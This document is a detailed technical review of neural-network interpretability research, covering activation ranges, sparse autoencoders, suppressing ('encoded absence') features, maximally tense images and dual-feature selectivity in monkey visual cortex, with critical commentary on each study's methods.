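Describing the overlap as "minimal" fits BERT fairly well, along with GPT-2 on DBPedia-14. Both models were fine-tuned on these categories, so their training favored separating them. Llama was not fine-tuned on them, and more than half of its comparisons on AG-News and three quarters of those on Emotions had an overlap above 50%. Llama's texts were also limited to those it had classified correctly, which probably removed many borderline cases. Separation also depends on depth. In GPT-2, the curves largely coincide in the early layers, and distinct curves appear from about the fifth or sixth of its 12 layers.

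Two Llama neurons resemble the invented neuron with cars in the middle. Haider and colleagues took texts from the bottom, centre and top of a category's range on each neuron, and had Gemini Pro name what the texts at each point had in common. Neuron 1525 is mainly associated with science and technology. Texts near the centre of that category's range were about microchips. Texts at the bottom leaned towards world news and sport, such as a story about mice altered to run for hours. Texts at the top leaned towards business, such as a story about subscription plans for Wi-Fi. On neuron 2587, business was in the middle, with science and technology above it and world news and sport below.

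Gemini Pro was given the category labels and each text's position in the activation range, so its descriptions aren't independent evidence. Also, the mouse story is still a science story, which suggests a gradual change in subject matter more than a boundary between two concepts.

The two neurons also suggest how a network could distinguish a category without relying on the middle of a single neuron's activation range. Science is in the middle on one of these neurons. But if the categories' averages follow the order of these examples, a suitably weighted difference between the activations, neuron 2587's minus neuron 1525's, is highest for science, lowest for business and intermediate for the rest.

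### Removing one range

To test whether the ranges matter, Haider and colleagues gave each concept c an activation range on each neuron,

[μ − 2.5σ, μ + 2.5σ],

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the neuron's activations for c. On a normal curve, this includes about 98.8% of the concept's activations. They selected the neurons most active for the concept (30% of them in Llama, 50% in GPT-2 and BERT) and set an activation to zero only when it fell inside the range. For comparison, they also set the same neurons to zero at every activation. A precise intervention should make the model fail on the target category and leave the other categories alone.

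| Fall in accuracy, percentage points | Whole neuron: target | Whole neuron: others | Range only: target | Range only: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, AG-News | 87.1 | 15.5 | 84.9 | 6.3 |
| GPT-2, Emotions | 73.5 | 10.3 | 73.7 | 4.4 |
| GPT-2, DBPedia-14 | 81.0 | 15.4 | 78.2 | 1.5 |
| Llama, AG-News | 93.4 | 66.0 | 93.5 | 48.4 |
| Llama, Emotions | 79.5 | 69.6 | 79.7 | 59.4 |
| Llama, DBPedia-14 | 99.2 | 91.2 | 98.6 | 66.3 |

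Removing only the activation range harms the target category as much as removing the whole neuron does, and harms the other categories less. In Llama, the other categories still lose 48 to 66 points when only the range is removed. With either method, BERT loses about 26 points on the target category of AG-News and nothing on the other categories.

Removing ranges also harmed Llama's general abilities less than removing whole neurons did. Its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 7.0 to about 8.0 when Haider and colleagues removed ranges, and to between 11.6 and 12.8 when they removed whole neurons. Removing ranges barely changed accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

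Much of this advantage follows from the design. A mask that spares some activations changes less than one that spares none, and it spares the other categories more often whenever the curves differ, even slightly. If two concepts have equal spreads and their means are two standard deviations apart, the range of one includes 69% of the other's activations. That share falls to 31% at three standard deviations and 7% at four, which is the distance between cars and cats on the invented neuron. The experiment therefore confirms that the curves differ and that these neurons affect the answer, but it doesn't establish that later layers treat a middle range differently from the activations above and below it.

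### Ranges in sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. Its units, called features, are meant to be closer to single concepts than the original neurons. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) compared SAE features with the original neurons in two language models, Gemma-2-2B and DeepSeek-R1. The paper is a follow-up published in the Findings of EACL, a language-processing conference. It used five datasets, namely AG-News, Emotions, DBpedia and two that label individual words, one by part of speech and one by type of name.

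They measured how far a neuron's curves differ with the Jensen–Shannon distance. For k concepts with densities f₁, …, fₖ and average density M, it is

D = √( [H(M) − (1/k) Σ H(fᵢ)] / log₂ k ),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. D is 0 if all the curves coincide and 1 if none overlap. Its square is the share of the information needed to identify the concept that the activation supplies, when all concepts are equally common.

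On the five datasets, D averaged between 0.31 and 0.41 for Gemma's neurons and between 0.45 and 0.71 for an SAE with about 65,000 features. A neuron with a D of 0.366, the average on AG-News, provides about 13% of the information needed to identify the category.

D can be fairly high even when a neuron completely fails to separate two concepts. When cars and cats occupy the same range on the invented neuron, D is about 0.76, because the activation separates both from the background. When cars occupy the middle range, D is about 0.96. Fereidouni and colleagues also assign a D of 1 to any unit that only one concept activates. Such a unit is an ordinary detector with no second range, and a sparse set of features is likely to contain more of them. The higher SAE scores therefore show better separation overall, but not necessarily more concepts with their own ranges.

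In the paper's first version, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025) also varied how many features were active at once. Fewer active features usually meant better separation, but on SST-2, reducing the number from 116 to 55 lowered the score by 18%. The larger SAE scored 0.219 on that dataset, compared with 0.386 for a smaller one and 0.183 for Gemma's own neurons. The published version doesn't use SST-2.

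The follow-up also repeated the removal experiment and added a method called APP, which takes the other concepts' curves into account. For each activation x, APP calculates

π(x) = f_c(x) / Σ fᵢ(x),

the probability that x came from the target concept c if all concepts are equally common. It then multiplies the activation by 1 − π(x), provided that x lies in the concept's range. The table gives the fall in the target's accuracy minus the average fall for the other concepts, so higher values are more selective.

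| Units and method | Parts of speech | AG-News | Emotions | DBpedia | Names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma neurons, whole neuron | 0.115 | 0.096 | 0.038 | 0.169 | 0.134 |
| Gemma neurons, range only | 0.151 | 0.081 | 0.036 | 0.168 | 0.135 |
| Gemma neurons, APP | 0.224 | 0.347 | 0.051 | 0.113 | 0.079 |
| SAE features, range only | 0.052 | 0.587 | 0.146 | 0.252 | 0.497 |
| SAE features, APP | 0.302 | 0.601 | 0.231 | 0.399 | 0.507 |

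On Gemma's own neurons, removing a range was hardly more selective than removing the whole neuron, except on parts of speech. This result is weaker than the one from GPT-2 and Llama. The clear benefit was that perplexity rose by only 0.7 to 2.3 with range removal, compared with 10.9 to 23.6 with whole-neuron removal. Across models and datasets, removal was more selective when D was higher, both for methods that use part of the activation scale (r = 0.77) and for whole-neuron removal (r = 0.66). Separable units are therefore easier to remove cleanly even when the method ignores ranges.

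### From language to vision

There seems to be no direct replication in a vision network, although a brief literature search could have missed one. The closest vision result comes from La Rosa and colleagues, who reported that labels change from one activation cluster to the next. They started from activation ranges and searched for matching labels, whereas a replication would start from labelled images and plot a curve for each concept.

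The curves would probably look different as well. After a ReLU, many activations are exactly zero, as they are for most images on AlexNet's Monarch unit, and a normal curve can't describe so many identical values. A fair replication would use activations from before the ReLU, then check how much of each curve lies above zero, since the ReLU removes the rest.

Some concepts share an activation range. Xu and colleagues, who studied models that take images and text, show a neuron that responds strongly to donuts and carrots. They looked only at the 50 samples that activated each neuron most, so they could find concepts that share the top of a neuron's range but not concepts that occupy different ranges.

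### When most images are background

Every text in these datasets belongs to one of the listed categories, but most images in a collection of photographs show none of the concepts under study. Images without those concepts affect the middle of the activation scale far more than the top.

Suppose the invented neuron's activation is around 0 for background, 2 for cars and 4 for cats. It processes 100,000 images, of which 98% are background, 1% cars and 1% cats.

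| Activation | Background (98,000) | Cars (1,000) | Cats (1,000) | Main concept's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 2,230 | 955 | 23 | 30% cars |
| Above 3 | almost none | 23 | 977 | 98% cats |

If each group had the same number of images, 95% of those in the range from 1 to 3 would be cars. The neuron would respond to each image in the same way, but there are so many more background images that the 2% with activations above 1 outnumber the cars by more than two to one.

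By Bayes' rule, making background images 98 times as common as cars divides the odds of a car against background by 98 at every activation. On this neuron, an activation of 2 is e⁸, or about 3,000, times as likely for a car as for a background image, so the odds are still about 30 to 1. An activation of 1 is equally likely for either, so the odds fall to 1 to 98. The base rate matters little for cats because their activations are further from the background's. An activation of 4 is e³² times as likely for a cat as for a background image, which no realistic base rate could offset.

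A narrower range isolates cars better. Cars become more likely than background above 1.57, and the range from 1.57 to 3 contains about 780 cars, 80 background images and 23 cats, so it is 88% cars. However, it misses 22% of the cars. This result also depends on the background activations having thin tails. The average kurtosis of up to 4.0 in Llama suggests somewhat more extreme values than a normal curve predicts. Because there are 98,000 background images, even slightly thicker tails would put many more of them in this range.

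A dataset without background therefore makes middle ranges look more selective than they are. It can also hide the fact that a concept is in the middle. With only cars and cats in the collection, a single threshold at 3 would separate them with 98% accuracy. APP has the same problem, because it assumes that concepts are equally common and considers only those on its list. At an activation of 1, it would put the probability of a car at about 50%, but the true probability in the mixed collection is 1%.

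The perplexity results are the closest to a test with background data, because they use ordinary text. The rise in Llama's perplexity from 7.0 to 8.0 shows that such text falls within the news categories' ranges often enough to affect the model's predictions. A vision study could measure this overlap directly by adding a large random sample of photographs to the labelled ones and reporting what share of the images in each range come from the random sample.

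### How later layers could use a middle range

A researcher can learn something from an activation range even if the range makes no difference to the network. Suppose a neuron's activation a is 0 for background, 2 for cars and 4 for cats. A later ReLU neuron whose only input is a computes max(0, wa + b), which never falls as a rises if w is positive and never rises if w is negative. No choice of w and b therefore gives a positive output for cars and zero for both background and cats.

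Three such neurons, combined as in the first section, form a hump that does exactly this:

g(a) = max(0, a − 1) − 2 max(0, a − 2) + max(0, a − 3).

| a | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| max(0, a − 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
| −2 max(0, a − 2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −4 |
| max(0, a − 3) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| g(a) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

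Below 1, all three neurons are off. Between 1 and 2, only one is on, and the sum rises with a slope of 1. Above 2, the neuron with weight −2 is also on, so the slope becomes 1 − 2 = −1. Above 3, the last neuron turns on and the slope returns to 0. On average, g is about 0.61 for cars and 0.004 for both background and cats, so a later layer has turned the non-monotonic feature for cars into an ordinary detector.

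Networks with skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged, need even less. One neuron computes max(0, a − 2), and a neuron in the next layer combines it with a itself:

max(0, a − 1 − 2 max(0, a − 2)).

This is the same hump. ResNets and transformers both have skip connections, so the cost of building one is low.

The final layer can favor a middle range of activations even if no neuron has a hump in its response. Suppose it gives background a score of 0, cars a score of 8a − 8 and cats a score of 16a − 32. None of these scores falls as a rises, yet cars have the highest score when a is between 1 and 3. Most classifiers convert scores into probabilities with softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides it by the total. The probability of "car" then rises to a peak at a = 2 and falls, and for equal numbers of images it matches Bayes' rule exactly. For the collection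 with 98% background, subtracting log 98, or about 4.6, from the car and cat scores makes the necessary adjustment and raises the lower limit of the car range to 1.57. Since Haider and colleagues intervened near the end of their models, this competition between scores could give a middle range an effect there even without a hump in any neuron's response.

This qualifies a remark by Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez that a deep network's last layer is always monotonic. The remark holds for each score, but not for softmax probabilities with three or more classes. In the chosen layer of their MonoNet, increasing a unit's activation can move each output in only one direction, so a middle range on the invented neuron couldn't produce the highest output for cars. Earlier layers would first have to turn that range into a detector, which MonoNet allows.

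Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez value the constraint because it lets them interpret one feature at a time. When a MonoNet misclassified a handwritten 5 as a 3, they could find a hidden feature that always counts in favour of 3, and then an image filter that always raises that feature. In an ordinary network, whether a feature counts for or against a class can depend on all the other features. A MonoNet with three units in the chosen layer was more accurate than both a decision tree and a points-based score on three of five small datasets, and less accurate than the better of them on the other two. The comparison didn't include an ordinary network of the same size, so it doesn't show how much the constraint reduces accuracy.

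Liu, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, point out a limitation of the positive weights that MonoNet uses. A ReLU network with no negative weights is always convex, so it can't level off or form a hump. A hump therefore needs a negative weight, like the −2 in g(a), though negative weights don't prove that a network has humps. In one network that Liu and colleagues certified as monotonic, the product of the weights was negative along 42,972 of 100,000 paths from input to output, but other paths always outweighed these.

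Their certificate instead uses the slope. They search all possible inputs for the lowest slope of the output with respect to one chosen input. If that lowest slope is not negative, the output never falls as the chosen input increases. Applied to g(a), the search would find a slope of −1 between a = 2 and a = 3. The same method could test how the later layers of a vision network use one neuron, but an exact search becomes impractical at around a thousand ReLU neurons. In a large network, researchers could measure the slope only at the activations they try, which could reveal a hump but could not prove that none exists.

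### Onion representations

Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found networks that do depend on magnitude along a direction. They trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), networks that process a sequence one item at a time, to repeat sequences of up to nine tokens drawn from 30 symbols. The network must store the whole sequence in a vector of N numbers before repeating it. It then receives each token it outputs as its next input.

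The smallest networks, with N of 48 or 64, used the same direction for a token at every position, rather than separate directions for each position, and encoded the position by the size of the contribution. Early tokens made large contributions and later ones progressively smaller ones. The network outputs the token with the largest contribution to the vector, subtracts that contribution, and repeats this with what remains. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the contributions have to be removed in order, like an onion's layers.

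In a simplified case with three positions, suppose that token A can appear in any combination of these positions and adds 1 to the value along its direction if it is in the first, 0.1 if it is in the second and 0.01 if it is in the third. Each digit of the value then shows whether A is in the corresponding position. The concept "A is third" occupies several separate ranges, since it is true at 0.01, 0.11, 1.01 and 1.11, and false at 0, 0.1, 1 and 1.1. If all eight cases are equally common, the AUROC is 1 for "A is first", 0.75 for "A is second" and only 0.625 for "A is third", although the value fully determines all three.

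Csordás and colleagues tested this account by changing the stored vector. To replace the token at position j, they added the difference between the two tokens' learned vectors, multiplied by a scale that depended on j. With N = 64, the network then output the intended sequence 87% of the time. The success rate fell to 21% when they held constant the parameters that made the scale vary properly with position. Interventions based on separate directions for each position, or for each pair of neighbouring tokens, succeeded at most 1% of the time.

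The argument depends on the failure of those alternatives, because a successful intervention doesn't by itself show which code a network uses. The onion intervention also worked 94–95% of the time in networks with N of 512 and 1,024, which did have separate directions for each position. Replacing those directions worked 91–100% of the time.

The example shows that training can produce a magnitude-based code that networks rely on. It provides little evidence about how common such codes are in vision. Only the smallest GRUs depended on it, on a task where tokens are output in a fixed order. An image classifier doesn't receive its own output back after each step, so any peeling would have to happen across successive layers. Csordás and colleagues consider it unclear whether onion representations are useful for more complex tasks.

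### A test of whether a network uses a range

Setting activations in a middle range to zero can't show that later layers respond specifically to that range. In the hypothetical neuron, this changes a car's activation from 2 to 0. The car score would drop if later layers used the range from 1 to 3, but it would also drop if they used a single threshold at 1 and relied on other neurons to exclude cats. Only raising the activation above 3 would distinguish the two cases.

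A suitable test would therefore vary this neuron's activation from its lowest natural value to its highest on a single image, holding the layer's other activations fixed and recording the outputs. If the network uses the middle range for cars, the probability of "car" should rise as a background image's activation goes from 0 to 2, then fall between 2 and 4. For a photograph of a car, the probability should fall whether the activation is raised or lowered from its original value. If the network uses only a threshold, raising the activation from 2 to 4 should not reduce the probability. If the network ignores the neuron, the outputs should not change.

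The fall in the probability of "car" above an activation of 2 needs a further check, since any large change to a network can lower its confidence. If the top range corresponds to cats, the probability of "cat" should rise as that of "car" falls, and changing a random neuron by a similar amount should not have the same effect. The curve should also appear across many images, because a single image may lie close to a boundary between classes for other reasons. Recording both the class scores before the softmax and the probabilities after it would show whether the hump comes from hidden neurons or from competition between classes in the softmax.

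A first test could raise neuron 136's activation from its typical value for dogs to its typical value for ski slopes. If ResNet-50 uses the neuron's moderate activations to identify dogs, this should make the network less likely to predict dog breeds and more likely to predict "ski". Changing one neuron among 2,048 may have too small an effect to measure, in which case the test would have to change a group of neurons whose activation ranges for these concepts are in the same order. The masking experiments on language models don't answer this question, because they weaken or remove activations and never raise them from one concept's range into another's.

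## Neurons with opposite concepts at their two ends

Later layers need something like the hump built from three ReLU neurons to pick out a middle range of activations. Two visual concepts can share a neuron without such a hump if one raises the neuron's activation and the other lowers it.

Suppose that, before the ReLU, a neuron averages 3 on cats, 0 on background scenes and −3 on cars, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for each, as for the earlier invented neurons. Then 99.9% of the cats fall above a threshold of 1.5, and 99.9% of the cars fall below a threshold of −1.5. The higher the activation, the more likely the image is a cat and the less likely it is a car, so the neuron is a monotonic feature for both. Only background scenes are most likely at intermediate activations. The neuron's AUROC is almost exactly 1 for cats and almost exactly 0 for cars, because cars produce low values.

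The ReLU removes half of this separation.

| Image | Before the ReLU | After the ReLU | After the ReLU, with the neuron's constant raised by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Background | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Car | −3 | 0 | 0 |

The next layer receives 0 for both a car and an empty street, so suppression looks the same as no response. Some of the difference remains, because about half the background scenes lie slightly above 0 and almost no cars do. The AUROC between background and cars drops from nearly 1 to 0.75, counting ties as half. If the neuron's constant is 1 lower, the AUROC drops to 0.51, while cats still stand out with an average of 2.

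The last column shows that how much information is lost depends on the neuron's resting level. If the constant is 3 higher, all three values pass through the ReLU and stay distinct. A network can also keep the information in another neuron with the opposite weights, which outputs 3 for cars and 0 for cats. Some activation functions, such as leaky ReLU, shrink negative values but still let them through.

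Researchers who record activations after the ReLU can lose the sign even where it matters to the network. In *What is Missing?*, Robin Hesse and colleagues point out that Oikarinen and Weng's linear explanations have this limitation in ReLU networks, although the explanations were designed to cover the whole activation range.

### Encoded absences

Hesse and colleagues call a suppressing concept an "encoded absence". Let f be a neuron's activation, x the rest of the image, and C a variable that is 1 if a concept is present and 0 if it is not. The neuron encodes the absence of the concept in the context x if

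f(x, C = 1) < f(x, C = 0).

The definition compares the same image with and without the concept. Photographs of cars may produce lower activations than photographs of streets for many reasons, so the averages of −3 and 0 alone would not establish an encoded absence. The definition is also easy to meet, since a drop in activation of any size in a single context is enough.

Hesse and colleagues combine a negative weight with a positive term to show that networks can build such a neuron. Their example is a network that has to distinguish two breeds of dog, Irish setters and Sussex spaniels. Suppose that p is the output of a neuron for setter muzzles, q is the output of a neuron for spaniel muzzles, and a neuron in the next layer computes max(0, p − q). If p is 3, this neuron outputs 3 when q is 0 and 0 when q is 3. Without p, it would compute max(0, −q), which is always 0 because the negative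 weight has nothing to cancel. The positive term can also come from an average over the previous layer or from the neuron's constant. A neuron that computes max(0, 3 − q) outputs 3 for every image without a spaniel, including images with no dog at all.

A classic model of motion detection in flies likewise subtracts leftward motion from rightward motion. An approaching predator produces motion in several directions at once, so the signals cancel and the fly doesn't mistake it for something moving to the right.

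Training can produce this arrangement too. Hesse and colleagues trained a two-layer network to decide whether an image of scattered coloured pixels contained a green one. Training gave the "no green pixel" output a positive weight from a channel that responds to red and blue, and a negative weight from a channel that responds to green. But it also gave the "green pixel" output a negative weight from the red and blue channel. The number of red and blue pixels was irrelevant to the right answer, so a network can encode the absence of a feature even when doing so isn't useful.

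### Finding what suppresses a neuron

Attribution methods divide a class score, or a neuron's activation, among the pixels of an image, giving positive values to pixels that raised it and negative values to pixels that lowered it. Researchers normally compute the "Irish setter" score on photographs of Irish setters, which rarely contain a spaniel. A spaniel's muzzle would lower the score, but attribution cannot show this effect in images without one.

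Hesse and colleagues instead compute attribution for the setter score on photographs of other classes, which they call non-target attribution. If a spaniel's muzzle lowers the setter score, the muzzle should receive negative values in a photograph of a spaniel. In the experiment with coloured pixels, this method marked the green pixel as evidence against "no green pixel", which ordinary attribution had missed.

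Attribution is noisy, and a negative value doesn't guarantee that removing the region would raise the score. Running it on every combination of class and photograph also takes a lot of computation. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, Hesse and colleagues therefore selected ten image patches with the lowest activation for each channel and analysed only the photographs they came from. The average amount of negative attribution was 178, compared with 112 for ten random photographs. The random photographs' high score could reflect both noise and real suppression.

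Hesse and colleagues' other method, visualisation by minimisation, adapts feature visualisation to search for images that minimise a neuron's activation instead of maximising it. The search has to use the value before the ReLU, because the ReLU turns every negative value into 0, which leaves no gradient to follow. The technique already existed, but they interpret its images as pictures of the concepts whose absence the neuron encodes.

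### Pasting patches into photographs

A minimised image shows only that something gives a low activation by itself. To test whether it suppresses the response to something else, Hesse and colleagues pasted a 48-by-48-pixel patch into a random corner of each of the 100 ImageNet photographs that most activated a channel. They did this for every channel in the last convolutional layer of VGG19 and ResNet-50.

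| Patch added to the photograph | VGG19, mean activation | ResNet-50, mean activation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 | 0.18 |
| Random | 2.68 | 0.16 |
| Most activating | 3.88 | 0.25 |
| Least activating | 0.94 | 0.03 |

The least activating patches lowered the average far more than random ones did. The difference was statistically significant for all 512 channels in VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50, and 615 of 768 neurons in a vision transformer. In ResNet-50, the effect was large in the first and last of the four stages and smaller in the middle two.

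These counts are not very surprising, because nearly every neuron has some negative weights, and choosing its least activating patches from a large collection will find inputs that trigger them. The experiment has no untrained network for comparison, so it doesn't show how much of the suppression is due to learning.

The averages were also taken before the ReLU, since some are negative in the tests with larger patches. Each is a mean over all positions in the channel's map, so a very low value in one corner can lower it without changing the response to the object elsewhere. Suppose a map has ten positions with a value of 3, and the patch changes one of them to −15. The mean drops from 3 to 1.2. A ReLU applied to each position would change the −15 to 0 and bring the mean to 2.7, so most of the apparent suppression would never reach the next layer.

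Hesse and colleagues also tested the effect on ResNet-50's final predictions. For each correctly classified photograph, they found the channel that contributed most to the prediction and pasted that channel's eight least activating patches around the border. The prediction changed in 84% of cases, compared with 8% for random patches. But a patch showing part of another animal can also add evidence for that animal. When they prevented any neuron's activation from rising above its original value, the prediction changed in 8.2% of cases, compared with 3.5% for random patches. This is much better evidence that suppression matters, though the effect is only about a tenth as large as the original figure suggested. They consider it a conservative estimate because they chose the patches using only one channel.

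They also looked at which concepts occupy the two ends. In three examples from ResNet-50, a channel that helps identify one class was suppressed by a related class. One channel, for example, responds to Border Collies and is suppressed by Leonbergers, another breed of dog. This would help the network distinguish similar classes. However, they picked three of eight patches by hand to make each end look coherent. For two of the channels, they published all eight of the least activating patches, and these show several concepts, so the low end of a neuron's range can be polysemantic too.

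### NOT in a label

The compositional labels described earlier can contain the word NOT, and it is tempting to interpret "animal AND NOT cat" as evidence that cats suppress the neuron. The search adds "NOT cat" if that makes the label overlap better with the places where the neuron fires strongly. It would do so for either of these neurons:

| Image | Neuron that ignores cats | Neuron that cats suppress |
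|---|---|---|
| Dog | 3 | 3 |
| Cat | 0 | −3 |
| Dog and cat together | 3 | 0 |

With a threshold of 2, both neurons fire for the dog and neither fires for the cat. They respond differently only to the photograph with both animals. If such photographs are rare in the collection, they barely affect the overlap score, and the two neurons get the same label.

Hesse and colleagues tested whether the concept that follows NOT in one of Mu and Andreas's labels suppresses the channel, using patches that contained that concept. Across VGG19 channels whose labels included a NOT, mean activation was 2.53 with a random patch and 2.51 with the NOT patch. In ResNet-50 it was 0.15 with either patch. These averages show no sign of suppression, though the concept may still suppress some individual channels.

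### A shortcut that works in both directions

Overlooking that a network encodes the absence of a concept can have practical consequences. In ISIC, a collection of photographs of skin lesions, benign lesions often appear next to a coloured patch, and a classifier can learn to rely on the patch. Hesse and colleagues strengthened this correlation by putting an artificial patch into every benign training image and none of the malignant ones.

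A common remedy penalises the network during training only if the patch contributes to the benign score. But the network picks whichever class has the higher score, so a patch that lowers the malignant score by 2 has the same effect as one that raises the benign score by 2. Hesse and colleagues therefore added a matching penalty on the malignant score, again computed on benign images with a patch.

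| Training | Patches on benign images, as in training: average accuracy | No patches: average accuracy | Patches on malignant images: accuracy on malignant | Patches on malignant images: average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 99% | 51% | 0% | 2% |
| Penalty on benign score | 92% | 77% | 17% | 41% |
| Penalty on both scores | 89% | 81% | 43% | 59% |

With the usual penalty, the network recognised 88% of malignant lesions without a patch but only 17% with one, so it was still treating the patch as evidence against malignancy. The extra penalty raised recognition of malignant lesions with a patch to 43%. It also raised average accuracy on images without patches to 81%, the same as for a network trained on images without patches.

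Hesse and colleagues conclude that the model is largely free of the bias. However, adding a patch to malignant images still halves the share of malignant lesions that the network recognises, which supports a weaker conclusion. The additional benefit over the usual penalty was similar when only half the training images followed the biased pattern (64% average accuracy on the reversed images, compared with 46%), but smaller in a vision transformer (60% compared with 56%).

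### Images that excite and inhibit a neuron at once

If the ReLU discards negative values, making them more negative has no benefit. In *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) argue that negative weights exist to stop a neuron from firing when it otherwise would. A duck's bill resembles a banana, so a banana detector needs negative weights to cancel the excitation that the bill causes. The most informative images would then be those that strongly excite and strongly inhibit the neuron at the same time, which Hamblin and colleagues call maximally tense images.

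To find them, they split the activation into contributions from an earlier layer. If that layer's neurons have activations h₁, h₂, …, hₙ, the contribution of neuron i is

Sᵢ = (∂f/∂hᵢ) × hᵢ,

which is its activation multiplied by the rate at which f changes with it. They add up the positive contributions to get the excitation E⁺ and the sizes of the negative ones to get the inhibition E⁻. The activation before the ReLU is then approximately E⁺ − E⁻. The approximation worked well for most layers, but much less well when they traced contributions back to the pixels or through batch normalisation.

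They applied this to 3b:379, the curve neuron in InceptionV1. With invented numbers, the kinds of image they found look like this:

| Image | E⁺ | E⁻ | Before the ReLU | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve at the preferred orientation | 5 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Curve at the opposing orientation | 1 | 5 | −4 | 0 |
| Both curves in different places | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Patch of plain colour | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

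The image with both curves gets the same activation as the plain patch, even before the ReLU. A middle value on this neuron is therefore ambiguous, even though the activation rises with one kind of curve and falls with the other. Recording the negative values distinguishes an opposing curve from a plain patch, but it doesn't distinguish an image with both curves from one with neither. Telling those two apart requires either the two sums or an intervention. Covering the opposing curve in the image with both would raise the activation from 0 to about 4, while covering part of the plain patch would change nothing.

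When a neuron has opposite concepts at its two ends, a middle value shows only that excitation and inhibition are about equal, and both may be zero. In the earlier invented neuron, cars occupied the middle range, so a middle value was good evidence of a car unless background images were very common.

Some tense images were easy to understand because the exciting and inhibiting curves were in different places. In others, both effects came from the same place, through different channels of the earlier layer. Hamblin and colleagues found these harder to interpret, so they synthesised separate images of what excited the neuron and what inhibited it.

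They also doubt that the least activating images explain much by themselves. In InceptionV1's first layer, these images look roughly like the most activating ones with the colours reversed, such as black above orange instead of orange above black. In late layers, the two sets seemed to have no visible relationship. In an experiment, people could learn to predict the least activating images from the most activating ones in the first layer but not in later ones.

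The Border Collie example, in which the two ends show related breeds, may differ from this result because of how the examples were chosen. Hamblin and colleagues showed randomly chosen units, whereas Hesse and colleagues chose channels that mattered for a particular class and then selected patches by hand. Related concepts at the two ends may be typical of some late neurons and rare among the rest.

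Tense images can also mislead. When a layer represents more features than it has neurons, unrelated features partly overlap, so one of them may excite a neuron by accident and a negative weight may cancel the error. Such an image has large values of both E⁺ and E⁻ but contains nothing the neuron is meant to detect. Hamblin and colleagues examined this problem in a small artificial network. Because of it, a high tension score is only a reason to look at an image more closely.

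### Suppression in the visual cortex

A brain cell can't fire at a negative rate, but many cells fire even when the animal sees only a grey screen. This resting rate acts like the raised constant in the first table. A cell that rests at 10 spikes per second can signal one feature by speeding up to 25 and another by slowing to 2.

Franke, Karantzas and colleagues studied such cells in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*. They recorded 453 neurons in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and 394 in V4, an intermediate area, while macaque monkeys looked at thousands of natural images. They then trained a "digital twin", a neural network that predicts each cell's response to an image, and used it to screen about 1.2 million photographs, far more than a monkey could view. They kept only cells whose average responses to new images correlated above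 0.4 with the predictions, which excluded about half of the V4 cells.

Some cells were sparse, responding strongly to a few images and hardly at all to the rest. Others fired above their resting rate for some images and below it for others. Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) used the same data in *Letting the Neural Code Speak* and classified 166 of 205 V4 cells and 343 of 438 V1 cells as non-sparse, or about 80% in each area. These counts include only well-predicted cells, and because sparseness is continuous, the cut-off was chosen for convenience.

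In non-sparse cells, the least activating images resembled one another about as much as the most activating ones did. Franke and Karantzas call this dual-feature selectivity. The features at the two ends were often qualitatively different, not simple inverses, much as in the late layers of InceptionV1. Features that activated one cell often resembled those that suppressed another. A population of such cells could therefore distinguish a suppressing image from an irrelevant one even if some cells were silent for both.

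Franke and Karantzas examined the images between the extremes by using a model of human similarity judgements to measure how closely about 200,000 rendered scenes resembled each cell's most and least activating images. In V4, predicted activity tended to rise with similarity to the most activating image and fall with similarity to the least activating one, a change they describe as approximately linear. A linear fit explained 23% of the variation for non-sparse cells on average, compared with 13% for sparse cells and about 4% when random images replaced the two extremes. The axis is real, at least in the digital twin, but it doesn't explain more than three quarters of the variation in a typical non-sparse cell's predicted responses.

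The recordings directly support the claim that some images suppress these cells. Among the test images the monkeys saw, the one with the lowest predicted response usually drove non-sparse cells below their resting rate. For sparse cells, the lowest prediction was uninformative. But the content of the extreme images and the linear axis depend on the digital twin. This matters especially for V4, where the twin takes its visual features from a ResNet-50 trained on photographs and learns only how to combine them for each cell. Some of the similarity to artificial networks could come from using those features. A separately trained network with a different design, used as a check, also predicted extreme responses to the extreme images.

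*A Tale of Two Tails* (Gondur, Stan and colleagues, 2026) independently found that the responses of visual cortical cells to natural images have two tails, which it links to preferred and "anti-preferred" stimuli. It suggests that encoding both may double a V4 population's capacity for feature selectivity. The cause of the suppression is still unresolved. A reviewer of *Dual-feature selectivity* objected that it was unclear what the inhibitory axes are and how they arise. Firing rates alone can't show which connections lower a cell's activity.

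### Descriptions of both ends

Lad and colleagues tested whether an AI model could describe the two ends in words. Gemini 3.0 Pro, a model that processes images and text, wrote detailed captions for the 15 images that activated each cell most and the 15 that activated it least, then summarised what each set had in common. An image generator made new pictures from these summaries, and the digital twin predicted the cell's response to them. Since the generator often put features in the wrong place or at the wrong size, Lad and colleagues also searched for the best rotation, scale and position for each picture, and did the same with random photographs for comparison.

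| Cells and target | Generated images | Random photographs |
|---|---|---|
| V4, above the 95th percentile | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| V4, below the 5th percentile | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| V1, above the 95th percentile | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V1, below the 5th percentile | 56.6% | 23.5% |

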